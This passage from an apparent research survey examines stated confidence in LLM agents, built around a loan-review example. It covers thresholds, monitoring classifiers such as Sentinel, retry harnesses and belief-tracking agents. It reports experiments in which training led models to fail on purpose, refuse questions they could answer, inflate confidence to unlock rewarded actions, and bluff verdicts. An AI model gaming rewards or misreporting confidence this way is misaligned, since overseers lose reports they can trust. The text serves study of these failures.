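
With an external threshold, a few lines of the lender's code would enter the agent's decision if the confidence score exceeded 0.75 and send the file to a loan officer otherwise. The agent would make a prediction on every file and never choose whether to escalate. Since the score doesn't depend on the threshold, raising the threshold can't make the code decide more files. The OLMo model that Moon fine-tuned on two thresholds had no such guarantee, and it answered more questions at 0.5 than at 0.3.

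Moon tested this kind of rule on 12 versions of small open models, using 500 short factual questions. Each model was first told to answer without abstaining, and the rule then compared P(True) for that answer with the threshold. The rule worked poorly with raw P(True). At a threshold of 0.75, it scored 0.65 points per question, while always abstaining would have scored 0.75.

Moon therefore recalibrated P(True), as in the fine-tuning experiment, so that a value of 0.95 becomes 0.60 if answers with that value are right 60% of the time. The table compares the recalibrated rule with the models' own choices when they were given the threshold and told to reply with only an answer or "I abstain". A right answer earns 1 point and an abstention earns the threshold. Gains are points per question above the score for always abstaining. The last column shows the gain from abstaining only on questions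 the model would get wrong.

| Threshold | Coverage, own choices | Coverage, external rule | Gain, own choices | Gain, external rule | Gain, perfect selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 46% | +0.025 | +0.092 | +0.237 |
| 0.75 | 9% | 17% | +0.008 | +0.012 | +0.119 |
| 0.9 | 8% | 4% | −0.005 | +0.001 | +0.047 |

At 0.5, the external rule scored higher for all 12 models. Moon found no clear difference in how well the rule and the models picked which questions to answer, so the gain probably came from answering more of them. At 0.75, the rule's advantage was small enough that it could have been due to chance. The rule accepted few answers at that level and scored only about a tenth of what perfect selection would have.

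Even these results overstate the rule's performance, because Moon recalibrated it on questions from the same sets as the test. When Moon recalibrated it on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and applied it to PopQA, which includes many obscure facts, the rule answered 29% of questions at a threshold of 0.75. It scored worse than always abstaining, and 0.071 points worse than the models' own choices. When Moon recalibrated it on PopQA and applied it to TriviaQA, the rule was too cautious, but it still beat the models' own choices at a threshold of 0.5.

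The same P(True) evidently corresponded to a lower chance of being right on PopQA. Similarly, a lender could lose money if its applicants changed after calibration, even though every decision complied with the threshold.

Recalibrating for new applicants requires new files with known outcomes. For OLMo 3 7B, with a 3-point penalty for errors, a rule calibrated on 100 questions lost 0.042 points per question at a threshold of 0.75. With 200 questions it gained 0.023, and with 2,540 it gained 0.036. RiskEval's outside rule needed no such data because it used the written confidence without adjustment, but on the hardest exam it never beat abstaining.

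### Stopping an agent partway

When an agent takes many steps, the software around it can intervene at several points. *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (Song, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes Sentinel, a system that monitors agents answering questions about intensive-care patients. The agent writes a query in SQL, the standard language for databases, reads the result, then writes another query or commits to an answer. Sentinel runs two small classifiers on the transcript as it grows. One estimates whether the database can answer the question, and the other whether the agent will reach a correct answer. Sentinel can refuse the question before the first query, stop the agent partway, or withhold the finished answer.

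A right answer earned 1 point, and so did refusing a question that the database couldn't answer. Refusing an answerable question earned 0, and a wrong answer lost L points. For finished answers, Sentinel used the usual threshold of L/(1 + L). With L = 1, it raised GPT-4o's score from +0.08 to +0.24 on 2,101 test questions. Coverage fell from 84% to 55%, and accuracy on the delivered answers rose from 54% to 69%.

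Refusing every question would have scored +0.03 at any penalty, because 3% of the questions were unanswerable. With L = 9, GPT-4o alone scored −3.02. Sentinel raised the score to +0.03 by withholding almost every answer, since its estimate exceeded the threshold of 0.9 on only three questions. That is a useful warning not to deploy the agent at such stakes, but the resulting system answers too few questions to be usable.

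The threshold formula can't be used to decide when to stop an unfinished run, because a doubtful run may recover once the agent sees another query result, and the score gives no credit for steps saved. Song and colleagues therefore chose the stopping point by trial on a separate set of 2,160 questions. With L = 1, early stopping saved 13% of GPT-4o's steps without lowering its score. Across five agents, it saved 13% to 28% of steps and lowered scores by at most 0.01 points. With L = 4 or 9, it saved 42% of GPT-4o's steps, but refusing every question at the start would have saved them all.

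Sentinel acts on the classifiers' estimates and never prompts the agent for its confidence. Song and colleagues argue that queries, error messages and empty results are better evidence than an agent's self-assessment, though they didn't test stated confidence as an alternative. The transcript did add information for some agents. For Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, the classifier's pairwise score for correctness rose from 74% with the question alone to 90% after one step.

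The score reached only 76% for GPT-4o by the end of the run, compared with 92% for the much weaker Phi-4-mini. GPT-4o's failures looked more like its successes, and Song and colleagues expect the signal to fade as agents improve. They also had to train the classifiers separately for each agent, on thousands of its past runs.

### Retrying when confidence is low

If another attempt is cheap, a doubtful answer needn't go to a person straight away. Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, found that nine models were generally more accurate on questions they rated as more likely to go well. But the models didn't reliably reason for longer when their ratings were low. Cao and colleagues then built a harness, meaning software that takes a model through fixed steps, to act on the ratings:

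1. The model looks at the problem and, without solving it, rates how likely it is to know the answer.
2. It solves the problem and rates its answer.
3. A small classifier, fitted on 100 problems with known answers, turns the two ratings into a decision to accept the answer or try again.
4. On a retry, the model sees its earlier answers, their ratings and its reasons for the ratings, but not its earlier reasoning. It gets at most four attempts.
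5. If there are several attempts, a separate judge picks one without seeing the ratings.

With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the harness raised accuracy from 48.3% to 56.9% on 1,859 science, programming and visual problems. It made an average of 2.4 attempts per problem, and the cost rose from $0.29 to $0.78. Making four attempts at every problem and having a model combine them gave 53.7% accuracy and cost $1.42.

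It is unclear how much of the gain came from the ratings. On a sample of 100 problems, the harness got 47.0% right, compared with 44.0% for a single attempt and 45.7% for retrying at random with the same average number of attempts. The sample is too small to establish the 1.3-point difference between the harness and random retrying. The ratings did help determine when to stop. First answers that the harness accepted were right 76.7% of the time, compared with 42.6% when stopping was random.

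In the full evaluation, accuracy rose from 16% to 42% on problems where the model gave its first answer a low rating, and fell from 67% to 64% where it gave a high one. The ratings varied far more between problems (standard deviation 0.27) than between attempts at the same problem (0.05). Cao and colleagues therefore hid the ratings from the judge, which chooses among attempts at one problem.

In this design the stated confidence governs an action, because the classifier's only inputs are the two ratings, but that action is limited to making more attempts at the problem. The harness always gives an answer, even if all four attempts had low ratings, so a lender would have to add escalation for those cases. The method also needs a model whose ratings are informative. Of the nine models, only Sonnet 4.6 passed every check that Cao and colleagues set for ranking answers and matching accuracy.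 They haven't tested the harness on long agent tasks.

### Giving the agent an estimate to reason with

A fixed rule is hard to write when the agent has many possible next steps. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) leaves the decision to the agent but puts estimates of what it doesn't know in the prompt.

Their simplest test is a game with three boxes, one of which holds a prize. The agent can name a box and end the game, or check a box first, which multiplies the eventual prize by a discount. In one game the chances were 4%, 68% and 28%, and the discount was 0.2. Naming the second box at once wins 0.68 on average. Checking it first is worth

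0.2 × (0.68 + 0.32 × 0.875) = 0.192,

where 0.875 is the third box's chance of holding the prize if the second is empty. The agent should therefore name the second box. With a discount of 0.9, checking would be worth about 0.87, and the agent should check.

Qwen3 8B followed the best policy in 94% of games when the prompt gave the chances and the model could reason first, but in only 20% when it had the chances and could not reason first. When the prompt left out the chances, the model followed the best policy in 23% of games. This last figure is weak evidence about its reasoning, because no agent could work out the best policy without the chances.

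A more realistic task asks the agent to compute a figure from a data file whose layout it doesn't know. In one example, it had to average the salaries in a file called must_eu.csv. A small predictor, trained on other files, used the file's name to estimate an 85% chance that semicolons separated the columns, a 59% chance of double quotation marks, and a 61% chance that there was no extra row at the top. The agent saw these estimates in its prompt. A right answer earned a reward of 1. Testing any of the three properties revealed the truth but multiplied the final reward by 0.77, and running code multiplied it by 0.35.

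The agent, which Ding and colleagues had already trained on such tasks, discussed the estimates and penalties at length, then tested the separator and the quotation marks. If the estimates were right, testing the other two properties and trusting the semicolon would have earned at least 0.85 × 0.77² × 0.35 ≈ 0.18 on average. Testing the separator, already the most certain of the three, limited the agent to about 0.16. Ding and colleagues present this example as cost-aware reasoning, but the agent didn't take the best action given the estimates and penalties it had discussed.

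The estimates still helped on average. The table shows the mean reward across 300 test files, each at four different prices for running code.

| | No estimates | Estimates in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.229 | 0.240 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.259 | 0.268 |

After training, the estimates added 3.5% to the reward. The gain was statistically clear when the penalty for running code was half that for a test or equal to it, but not when it was two or four times as large. The agents' behaviour differed more than their rewards. Without estimates, the trained agent always ran a test before any code, regardless of the penalties, although it had seen the same file names and formats during training. With estimates, it changed its order as the penalties changed. When Ding and colleagues supplied confidently wrong estimates, the reward fell to 0.203, well below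 that of the agent trained without any.

In a third task, Qwen3 8B supplied the estimate itself by stating how likely it was to answer a factual question correctly. Software recalibrated this number, which cut its calibration error from 62 to 3 points, and put the result back in the prompt. The model then chose whether to answer immediately or to search first and accept a smaller reward. Including the recalibrated number raised the model's average reward only from 0.283 to 0.293 on 1,000 questions. A lender could do the same for the loan agent, but the agent could still ignore the number.

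### Acting from written beliefs

*Agent-BRACE* uses one model to write beliefs and another to choose actions, which removes most of the information other than the stated beliefs that the agent could act on. The two models play text games where they explore rooms, unlock doors and look for objects. On each turn, the belief writer reads the goal, its previous list of beliefs and the latest observation, then writes an updated list. It gives each belief one of seven labels, ranging from "confirmed" through "probable" and "possible" to "unknown". The action model sees only the goal, the new list and the latest observation. If the agent found a locked door ten turns ago, the action model can learn this only from the list.

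The researchers first fine-tuned the writer on lists by GPT-5.4 mini, mainly to teach it the format, and then trained both models together with reinforcement learning. The action model earns 1 for winning the game and 0 otherwise. The writer earns

format × (tracking + correctness + diversity + success) / 4.

A badly formed list scores 0 for format, which cancels the other scores. Another language model grades tracking (whether the list adds new facts and drops outdated ones) and correctness (whether the claims and labels match the true state of the game). The diversity score is highest when the writer uses all seven labels equally often, and the success score depends on whether the agent wins.

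The next table shows the average share of games won across three kinds of game, two of which the models hadn't trained on.

| Version | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning with the full history | 58.3% | 74.0% |
| *Agent-BRACE* | 72.8% | 79.3% |
| Only two labels, "confirmed" and "unknown" | 68.3% | 65.3% |
| Writer rewarded only for success | 71.3% | 60.8% |
| Writer left out of the reinforcement learning | 51.3% | 56.7% |
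| Plain summary instead of labelled beliefs | 39.4% | 45.3% |

Training the writer together with the action model mattered most, adding more than 20 points for both models. The finer labels added 4.5 points for the smaller model and 14 for the larger. In cooking games, the method did worse than ordinary reinforcement learning, with Qwen3 4B winning 69.0% of the time compared with 75.5%. Removing the rewards for tracking and correctness raised its win rate there to 82.0%, but lowered its average over all three kinds of game to 75.3%.

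The labels worked poorly as probabilities. The researchers assigned each one a number, from 1 for "confirmed" down to 0 for "unknown", and calculated a Brier score. The score improved from 0.40 at the start of a game to 0.28 by the fourteenth step. Assigning every claim a probability of 0.5 would have scored better, at 0.25, though the researchers mistakenly describe 0.28 as well below that chance level.

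Part of the problem is that the conversion treats "unknown" as certainly false, when the label means a lack of evidence. Claims with that label were true 68% of the time early on. The diversity reward may also lead the writer to hedge on well-supported claims, because it rewards an even spread of labels regardless of how the evidence is spread. The top labels were much more reliable, and "confirmed" claims were true at least 95% of the time.

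The written list must have a large influence on the action, because it is the action model's only record of the past. It is less clear that the action model treats the labels in the list as probabilities. The success reward could train the writer to put "confirmed" wherever that word makes the action model open the right door. The word would then be a signal between the two models, and a person who read it as a level of confidence would misunderstand it.

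The correctness reward discourages this, but it counts for no more than the success reward. Qwen2.5 3B won almost as often when its writer wasn't rewarded for accuracy, so accurate claims weren't essential to winning. The accuracy of "confirmed" claims, though, suggests that this label kept its ordinary meaning under the full reward. The ablations can't settle the matter because they changed how the models trained and didn't alter the labels in a finished list. A more informative test would be to change "possible" to "confirmed" in such a list and observe the next action.

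### Guarantees, needs and long tasks

| Design | What it guarantees | What it needs | Where it fails over many steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| External threshold | A higher threshold never leads to more actions | Labelled cases similar to the new ones | It judges one answer at a time, not a plan |
| Classifiers that read the transcript | No answer below the threshold goes out | Thousands of past runs by the same agent | It has no formula for when to stop an unfinished run |
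| Retry harness | Low ratings lead to another attempt, up to a limit | About 100 labelled problems and a model with informative ratings | It assumes that the agent can start again |
| Estimates in the prompt | Nothing | A good estimator for each source of uncertainty | The agent can misjudge what its next step is worth |
| Written beliefs | Earlier events affect actions only through the list | Joint training and a judge that knows the true state | An omission from the list can mislead every later step |

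The guarantees are strongest where software makes the choice, but none of them ensures that the stated confidence is accurate. For an agent that checks its own work, a guarantee that applies only to the final answer also doesn't prevent damage from earlier steps. Stopping Sentinel's agents partway was harmless because they only read from a database, but stopping or restarting an agent doesn't undo a letter it has already sent to an applicant.

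In a long task, an agent can also be confident in every step but not in the result. An agent that is 95% sure of each of 20 independent steps has only a 36% chance of getting them all right, yet every step would pass a 75% threshold. To have a 75% chance overall, it would need to be about 98.6% sure of each step. Applying that threshold to every step would halt the agent constantly, often over steps it could easily correct.

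A lender would probably do better to put the external threshold just before steps the agent can't undo, such as entering the loan decision, and to base it on confidence in the finished result. Before then, the agent could use estimates like those in *Calibrate-Then-Act* to decide what to look up. Sentinel already divides the work roughly this way, although its agent gets no estimates while it explores. The lender would have to take care if it later trained the agent with the threshold in place. Song and colleagues warn that the agent might then learn to look confident instead of being right.

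## How can training distort the stated confidence or the work itself?

The danger that Song and colleagues warn of has hardly been tested, but other kinds of damage are better documented. Experiments have produced models that fail questions on purpose to earn a better calibration score, models that refuse questions they can answer, and models that state the same few numbers whatever the question. No published experiment appears to have trained an agent that must state high confidence before it can take a rewarded action, so the evidence on that incentive comes from theory and from prompted models.

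### Failing on purpose

RLCR pays 1 for a right answer and subtracts the Brier score. Suppose a developer who wants better calibration subtracts twice the Brier score instead. A model that has a chance p of being right, and says so, then earns on average

p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1).

When the reward subtracts two Brier terms, an honest attempt at a question the model has probability p = 0.3 of answering correctly earns −0.12 on average. If the model instead writes nonsense and states a confidence of 0, it is certainly wrong but perfectly calibrated, and it earns 0. Giving up therefore earns more than an honest attempt whenever p is below 0.5. Tan and colleagues call this deliberate failure "confidence reward hacking". With a single Brier term, the honest attempt earns p² on average, or 0.09 at p = 0.3, so giving up never earns more.

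The doubled term also discourages learning. A model that improves from a 10% to a 20% chance on a hard question, and reports both honestly, sees its average reward fall from −0.08 to −0.12.

With a weight k on the Brier score, an honest attempt has an expected reward of p(1 − k + kp), and giving up scores higher whenever p is below 1 − 1/k. A weight of 2 therefore acts as an unintended abstention threshold of 0.5. A loan-review agent trained this way would write 0 on files that it could have marked 0.2 or 0.45, and the loan officer would lose that information, even if the lender did not mind the agent declining its weakest files.

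The rewards that Tan and colleagues proved to be weighted averages over thresholds can also be recognized directly. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer with stated confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. A smooth reward gives no incentive to cheat in this way exactly when

f′(c) = (1 − c)w(c) and g′(c) = −c w(c), for some w(c) that is never negative, and

f(c) ≥ g(c) as c approaches 0.

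The first line makes the reward proper, and the second makes effort worthwhile. For an honest model, a small gain in accuracy raises the expected reward by f(c) − g(c) per unit, and this difference is smallest at c = 0. With a Brier weight of k, a right answer stated at 0 earns 1 − k and a wrong one earns 0, so k must not exceed 1. A logarithmic score violates the second condition because ln(c) falls without limit as c approaches 0. A developer can fix this by giving the score a small weight and forbidding confidences very close to 0.

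The table shows the results when Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 3B with five rewards. The HotpotQA questions had two paragraphs removed at random, which sometimes took away information the model needed. DeepMath is a collection of mathematics problems.

| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 21.0% | 39.4% |
| Correctness minus Brier score | 63.2% | 20.3% | 38.0% |
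| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | 53.0% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 20.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| The same, with the logarithmic score weighted 0.19 | 62.7% | 20.9% | 40.6% |

With the Brier term doubled, accuracy on HotpotQA fell by the largest proportion on the hard questions, as expected from the arithmetic. In the last training batch, the model gave an answer in all eight replies to one question, with a confidence of 60 or 70 out of 100. To another question, all eight replies were "Unknown" or something similar, each with a confidence of 0. Gemma 4 E2B behaved much the same way, abstaining on 67% of the hard questions with the doubled term and on 0.3% with the correctness reward.

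The theory does not fully predict what training does. The doubled term did almost no harm on plain HotpotQA or on BigMath, another mathematics dataset. Yet the model solved only about a third of the hard BigMath problems and would have received more reward by giving up on many of them. One reward that satisfies both conditions still cut DeepMath accuracy by 13 to 20 points. Tan and colleagues leave open what determines whether a model finds the loophole.

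Training can also reinforce wrong answers when the algorithm compares each response's reward with the group average. *ConfClip* (2025) multiplies the reward by the model's confidence s, so a right answer earns s and a wrong one earns −s. If every response to a hard problem is wrong, the least confident one still earns an above-average reward, and the algorithm makes that wrong answer more likely. *ConfClip* limits the size of the reward to keep such updates small.

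### Refusing questions the model can answer

Rewarding abstention directly, with a penalty for errors, can also teach a model to abstain on questions it would usually get right. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an error loses 3, and abstaining earns 0. The model has a 95% chance of answering correctly on half of the training questions and a 20% chance on the other half. Answering everything averages 0.8 points on the easy questions and −2.2 on the hard ones, or −0.7 overall. Answering only the easy half would raise the overall average to 0.4, but a model that has not yet learned to tell the halves apart can improve its reward simply by abstaining more on all questions.

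A model that almost never answers may get stuck there. *Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a simplified model. If the model answers with probability π, the reward gradient for this choice contains the factor π(1 − π). The factor is 0.25 at π = 0.5 but about 0.001 at π = 0.001, so a model that rarely answers barely learns that answering would earn more reward. Developers often add a penalty for drifting away from the original model, but in its usual form the penalty's gradient contains the same factor, so its pull back fades at the same time. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from negative values toward zero, so the training curve looks like progress.

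The collapse occurred in all three runs with Qwen2.5 1.5B. On 500 trivia questions that the model could answer, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. When Che and colleagues forced it to answer those questions, it was still right at least 94% of the time. In a control, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, and the median stayed at 1.000, so the signal from the hard questions had caused the model to stop answering the easy ones. In a single run with the 7B version, the model also collapsed within ten steps, answered almost nothing for about 6,000 more, and then began answering again.

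Che and colleagues built their training mixtures so that answering everything would lose points, and their model had to commit to answering or refusing with its first token. Other projects have trained abstention without such a collapse. Wei and colleagues used a penalty of only 1. He and colleagues mixed high confidence targets with low ones, at which answering usually gains points, and this may have prevented a collapse. But the logic-puzzle model that Mohamadi and colleagues trained with a penalty of 20 also collapsed, abstaining on every problem.

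Che and colleagues instead recommend a form of RLCR that uses an external threshold and gives correctness more weight than the Brier score. With this method, the 1.5B model's coverage on the same mixture rose from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. They read the confidence from the model's activations with a linear probe, so the experiment doesn't show that confidence stated in writing would work as well. The extra weight on correctness strengthens the incentive to try on hard questions, which Xuan and colleagues found too weak in RLCR.

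### The same few numbers

Models already repeat a few round confidence values before reinforcement learning, a pattern that Rodriguez and Rohrbach set out to correct in models trained with RLCR. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled answers from Qwen3 8B, Gemma 4 E2B and OLMo 3 7B before any confidence training. Each model gave most of its answers, right or wrong, one of a few high confidence values, and stated less than 0.5 in under 5% of cases. RLCR then lowered Qwen3 8B's calibration error but did not improve its ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. On a harder mathematics test, the trained model's accuracy dropped by 39.1%, but its average confidence dropped by only 9.7%.

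Reinforcement learning can only reward numbers that the model actually writes. Suppose the true probability is 0.3, and the model writes 0.9 in 99% of its attempts and 0.3 in the other 1%. In a group of eight attempts, there is a 92% chance that 0.3 never appears, so the algorithm has nothing better than 0.9 to reinforce. The general formula is

push toward a number = probability of writing it × (its expected score − the current average score).

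Here the push toward 0.3 is about 0.0036. If the model wrote the two numbers equally often, the push would be 0.09, or 25 times as strong.

The proposed remedy widens the range of stated confidence before reinforcement learning starts. The researchers fine-tuned the model on its own responses, replacing each stated confidence with the average of the model's success rate on that question and a score of 1 if the response was right or 0 if it was wrong. If the model solves a problem 60% of the time, its right answers get 0.8 and its wrong ones 0.3. They used the same number of examples for each confidence value, and trained on the reasoning only when the answer was right, so that the model wouldn't imitate its own mistakes. This improved calibration and ranking in five reinforcement learning methods and left accuracy about the same.

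In several of Tan and colleagues' runs, the model's stated confidence settled at about 0.1 and stayed there for hundreds of steps while accuracy kept rising. In one reply, the model explained that its answer came directly from a source and that nothing contradicted it, then gave its confidence as 10 out of 100. It had probably taken the scale to run from 0 to 10. Most of the repeat runs didn't show the problem. If a lender's agent had learned this behavior, it would escalate every file while giving a written justification for approving it.

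### When better calibration costs accuracy

Even a reward that can't be gamed may slow the model's progress. Suppose an agent handles a type of file in two ways. When it reasons thoroughly, it states a confidence of 0.95 and is right 70% of the time. When it reasons hastily, it states 0.6 and is right 50% of the time. Training for calibration can favour the hasty responses because they are less overconfident, although it would be better for the agent to keep reasoning thoroughly and state 0.7.

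*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* proves a general version of this conflict. If a model is overconfident and its more confident responses are more often right, the update that best improves calibration lowers accuracy, and the update that best improves accuracy worsens calibration. The proof covers updates that make whole responses more or less likely. This result also helps explain why ordinary training makes overconfidence worse. When the researchers rewarded Qwen3 8B only for right answers, its average confidence on competition problems rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98.

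Some models lose more accuracy than others when trained with the Brier term. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained three models on mathematics with and without it.

| Model | Mathematics, correctness only | Mathematics, RLCR | Other subjects, correctness only | Other subjects, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56.9% | 54.8% | 47.6% | 46.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 66.6% | 66.0% | 47.2% | 51.0% |
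| Llama 8B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 59.5% | 52.1% | 40.5% | 42.1% |

RLCR lowered mathematics scores by between 0.6 and 7.4 points, but two of the three models did better with it on subjects they hadn't trained on.

Applying the calibration reward only to the tokens that state the confidence avoids most of the conflict. Trained this way, Qwen3 8B matched ordinary training on five mathematics tests and beat RLCR by 4.3%. Lee and Lee instead have the model state a second confidence number during its reasoning, and penalize it when the two numbers disagree on a right answer or when the second is high on a wrong one. This recovered much of the lost accuracy, but the combined reward is no longer proper. If both parts of the penalty have a weight of 1, a model with a 60% chance of being right maximizes its expected reward by stating about 48%.

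### Rewards for agreeing and for being certain

Companies also train chatbots on people's ratings, and people may prefer answers that agree with them and sound sure. The controlled evidence that such training damages calibration is weak. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) rewarded Qwen3 8B for agreeing with wrong answers planted in the prompt, with a bonus for language that expressed certainty. The model's calibration error on 1,000 exam questions rose from 9.7 to 10.3 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.38). The test measured the probabilities the model gave to four answer options, so it doesn't show how such training affects stated confidence. The training may also have been too weak, since the untrained model corrected the planted error in two of three sampled prompts.

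Rewarding certainty itself has clearer effects. *Intuitor*, introduced in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), uses no answer key and rewards a model for concentrating its probability on few possible next tokens. When the researchers optimized this certainty directly as a loss, accuracy rose at first and then collapsed. They found their reinforcement learning version stable, but *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) reports runs of Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 3B with the same reward in which certainty kept rising while accuracy on mathematics fell to zero. The models in these experiments never stated a confidence, but the results show that training can raise a measure of certainty even as accuracy falls.

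### A number that unlocks an action

Suppose the lender trains the loan agent with the external threshold in place. The software enters a decision only if the agent states a confidence of at least 0.75, and training gives 1 point for each correct decision entered and 0 for anything else. On one file, the agent has made a prediction that has a 60% chance of being right, but has not yet stated its confidence. If it writes 0.6, the software escalates the file and the agent gets nothing. If it writes 0.75, it gets 0.6 points on average, so training would push it to overstate its confidence.

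Adding the Brier score to the reward partly discourages inflated confidence. Writing 0.75 instead of 0.6 lowers the expected reward by 0.15² = 0.0225 times the weight on the score. At a weight of 1, this is far too little to offset a gain of 0.6, and the agent does best to write 0.75 on every file with a true probability between 0.25 and 0.75. Raising the weight to 10 moves the lower limit only to 0.52, and a weight of 100 moves it to 0.67. If the same reward also trains the predictions, a weight that high lets the agent earn more by failing on purpose.

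Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, give the general rule. If crossing the cut-off is worth b, the honest number lies a distance d below it, and the Brier score has weight η, then inflating pays whenever

b > ηd².

A model gains the full benefit as soon as its stated confidence reaches the cut-off, while the penalty for a small exaggeration is tiny. So no finite weight on that penalty prevents exaggeration in cases just below the cut-off.

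The agent has an incentive to inflate its stated confidence because the training reward doesn't match the threshold. If training also deducted 3 points for each wrong decision entered, unlocking any file below the threshold would lose points on average, and the agent would have no reason to inflate. The risk comes from rewards that favor acting more than the lender does, such as a point for every completed task, or for every correct decision with no penalty for errors.

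These are predictions about an agent that maximizes its reward. The closest measurements come from models that were told about the incentive in a prompt. Zhou and colleagues had groups of six agents, built on Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro models, compete to have their work selected. The two agents that stated the highest confidence won, and agents could change their stated confidence but not their answers. When selection was the only incentive, stated confidence rose by 0.218 on average, and 95.8% of the agents that could gain by crossing the cut-off did so. Adding a Brier score reduced the rise to 0.070, but 51.6% of the agents that could gain still crossed the cut-off.

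In *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026), a model earned a fee whenever a user delegated a task to it, whether or not it succeeded. The researchers told the model its true chance of success, but it still claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. Honest miscalibration therefore can't explain the overconfidence. In the researchers' theory, an agent that expects to fail may also understate its confidence so that the user keeps the task and never sees the failure.

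Training can similarly distort verdicts, not just numerical confidence. In *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026), a model judges whether a program is correct. The verdict "correct" always receives a reward of b, even if the model is bluffing, because the reward doesn't check it. The verdict "buggy" receives r only if the model supplies an input on which the program fails. If the model finds such an input with probability p, an honest attempt on a buggy program has an average reward of pr. Across code, logic and mathematics tasks, no run in which pr exceeded b at the start ended with the model bluffing almost everywhere. When pr started below b, most runs ended that way, unless the model got better at honest attempts quickly enough. On one logic task, a probe fitted before training could still read the truth from the activations of a model that had stopped telling it, so training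 had changed the model's report without removing its knowledge.

Rewarding the honest verdict too much caused the opposite error. When the reward for an honest attempt was initially three times the reward for a bluff, two code models ended up calling about half of the correct programs buggy. A lender that rewarded its agent too much for escalating could similarly expect unnecessary escalations.

A stated confidence that unlocks actions but is never checked against outcomes resembles the unchecked verdict. Scoring confidence against outcomes does help agents. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trained stated confidence on whether whole episodes succeeded, in three simulated environments, and raised its pairwise score from 46–58% to 68–85%. But the selection experiment suggests that this scoring is not enough by itself when the stated number also brings a reward.

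Economists have studied this problem in human experts. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) shows that an expert who cares about the decision has a reason to misreport, and designs scoring rules that compensate for the expert's stake. Zhou and colleagues tested such compensation by subtracting the benefit of being selected from the agent's payoff. The agents also had a tool that calculated the payoff of each possible report. With the Brier score alone, 75.3% crossed the cut-off, compared with 2.1% with compensation. To use compensation in training, the lender would have to know how much reward an unlocked action brings, because any benefit not subtracted restores the incentive to misreport near the cut-off. As with a consistency loss, training would also require grading predictions on escalated files, though a random sample of them would be enough.

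## How could one verify that the number governs the action?

A lender that has trained its agent to act on its stated confidence can't verify that the training worked by counting escalations, because a model can abstain often without following the threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, the 12 small open models that Moon tested abstained on an average of 20% of the 500 questions. Adding a line that told the models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the rate to 91%. Even with that line, the models did not, on average, abstain more when the prompt demanded more certainty. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it.

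With the line, the models already abstained on 93% of questions at a threshold of 0.5, which left little room for a higher threshold to raise the rate. That can't be the whole explanation, because four other models abstained on only 38% to 66% of the questions with the same line, and the higher threshold raised their rates by at most 3.4 points. Changes in wording affected abstention far more than the higher threshold did. At a threshold of 0.75, asking for a short reply lowered the 12 models' abstention rate to 9%. With a sentence permitting "I don't know" and no threshold, the rate was 55%.

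### Decisions that reverse

Moon's consistency check looks for cases that a model declines at one threshold but accepts at a higher one, a pattern that fixed beliefs can't explain. The table shows how an invented agent might treat four files, each at three thresholds.

| File | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.75 | Threshold 0.9 | Belief that would explain the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | act | act | act | above 0.9 |
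| B | act | act | escalate | between 0.75 and 0.9 |
| C | act | escalate | escalate | between 0.5 and 0.75 |
| D | escalate | act | escalate | none |

The agent acts on three files at a threshold of 0.5, three at 0.75 and one at 0.9. Its coverage never rises as the threshold rises, so the totals look compliant. The problem is visible only in file D, which the agent escalates at 0.5, implying a belief of at most 0.5, but acts on at 0.75, implying a belief above 0.75.

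Moon looked for such reversals across five thresholds from 0.5 to 0.99. They occurred on 13.5% of the questions on average, ranging from 1.4% to 40.1% depending on the model. Some may be noise, and a high threshold in the prompt might make a model less sure of its answer.

With the "I abstain" line, reversals fell to between 0.2% and 7.6%, mostly because the models declined nearly every question. OLMo 3 7B declined 483 of the 500, which is the right policy for a model that estimates its chance of answering each correctly at below one half. When Moon made it answer those 483, it got 32% right. A model can therefore pass the reversal test, and even estimate its own ability roughly correctly, without any sign that it uses the threshold.

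### Supplying the probability

A model may ignore a threshold because it has no usable estimate of its chance of being right, or because it has one and doesn't compare it with the threshold. To separate these causes, Moon showed each model a question and its own earlier answer, stated the probability that the answer was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. Let the drop be the model's probability of giving the answer at a threshold of 0.5 minus the same probability at 0.9. The measure is

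responsiveness = average drop at stated probabilities of 60, 70, 80 and 85% − average drop at 20, 40 and 95%.

The rule requires different choices at the two thresholds only for the probabilities in the first group. A model that follows the rule exactly scores 1, and one that ignores the threshold scores 0. The 12 models averaged 0.037. A model that responds gradually can score about 0.22 even with correct cut-offs, but these models' cut-offs were also wrong.

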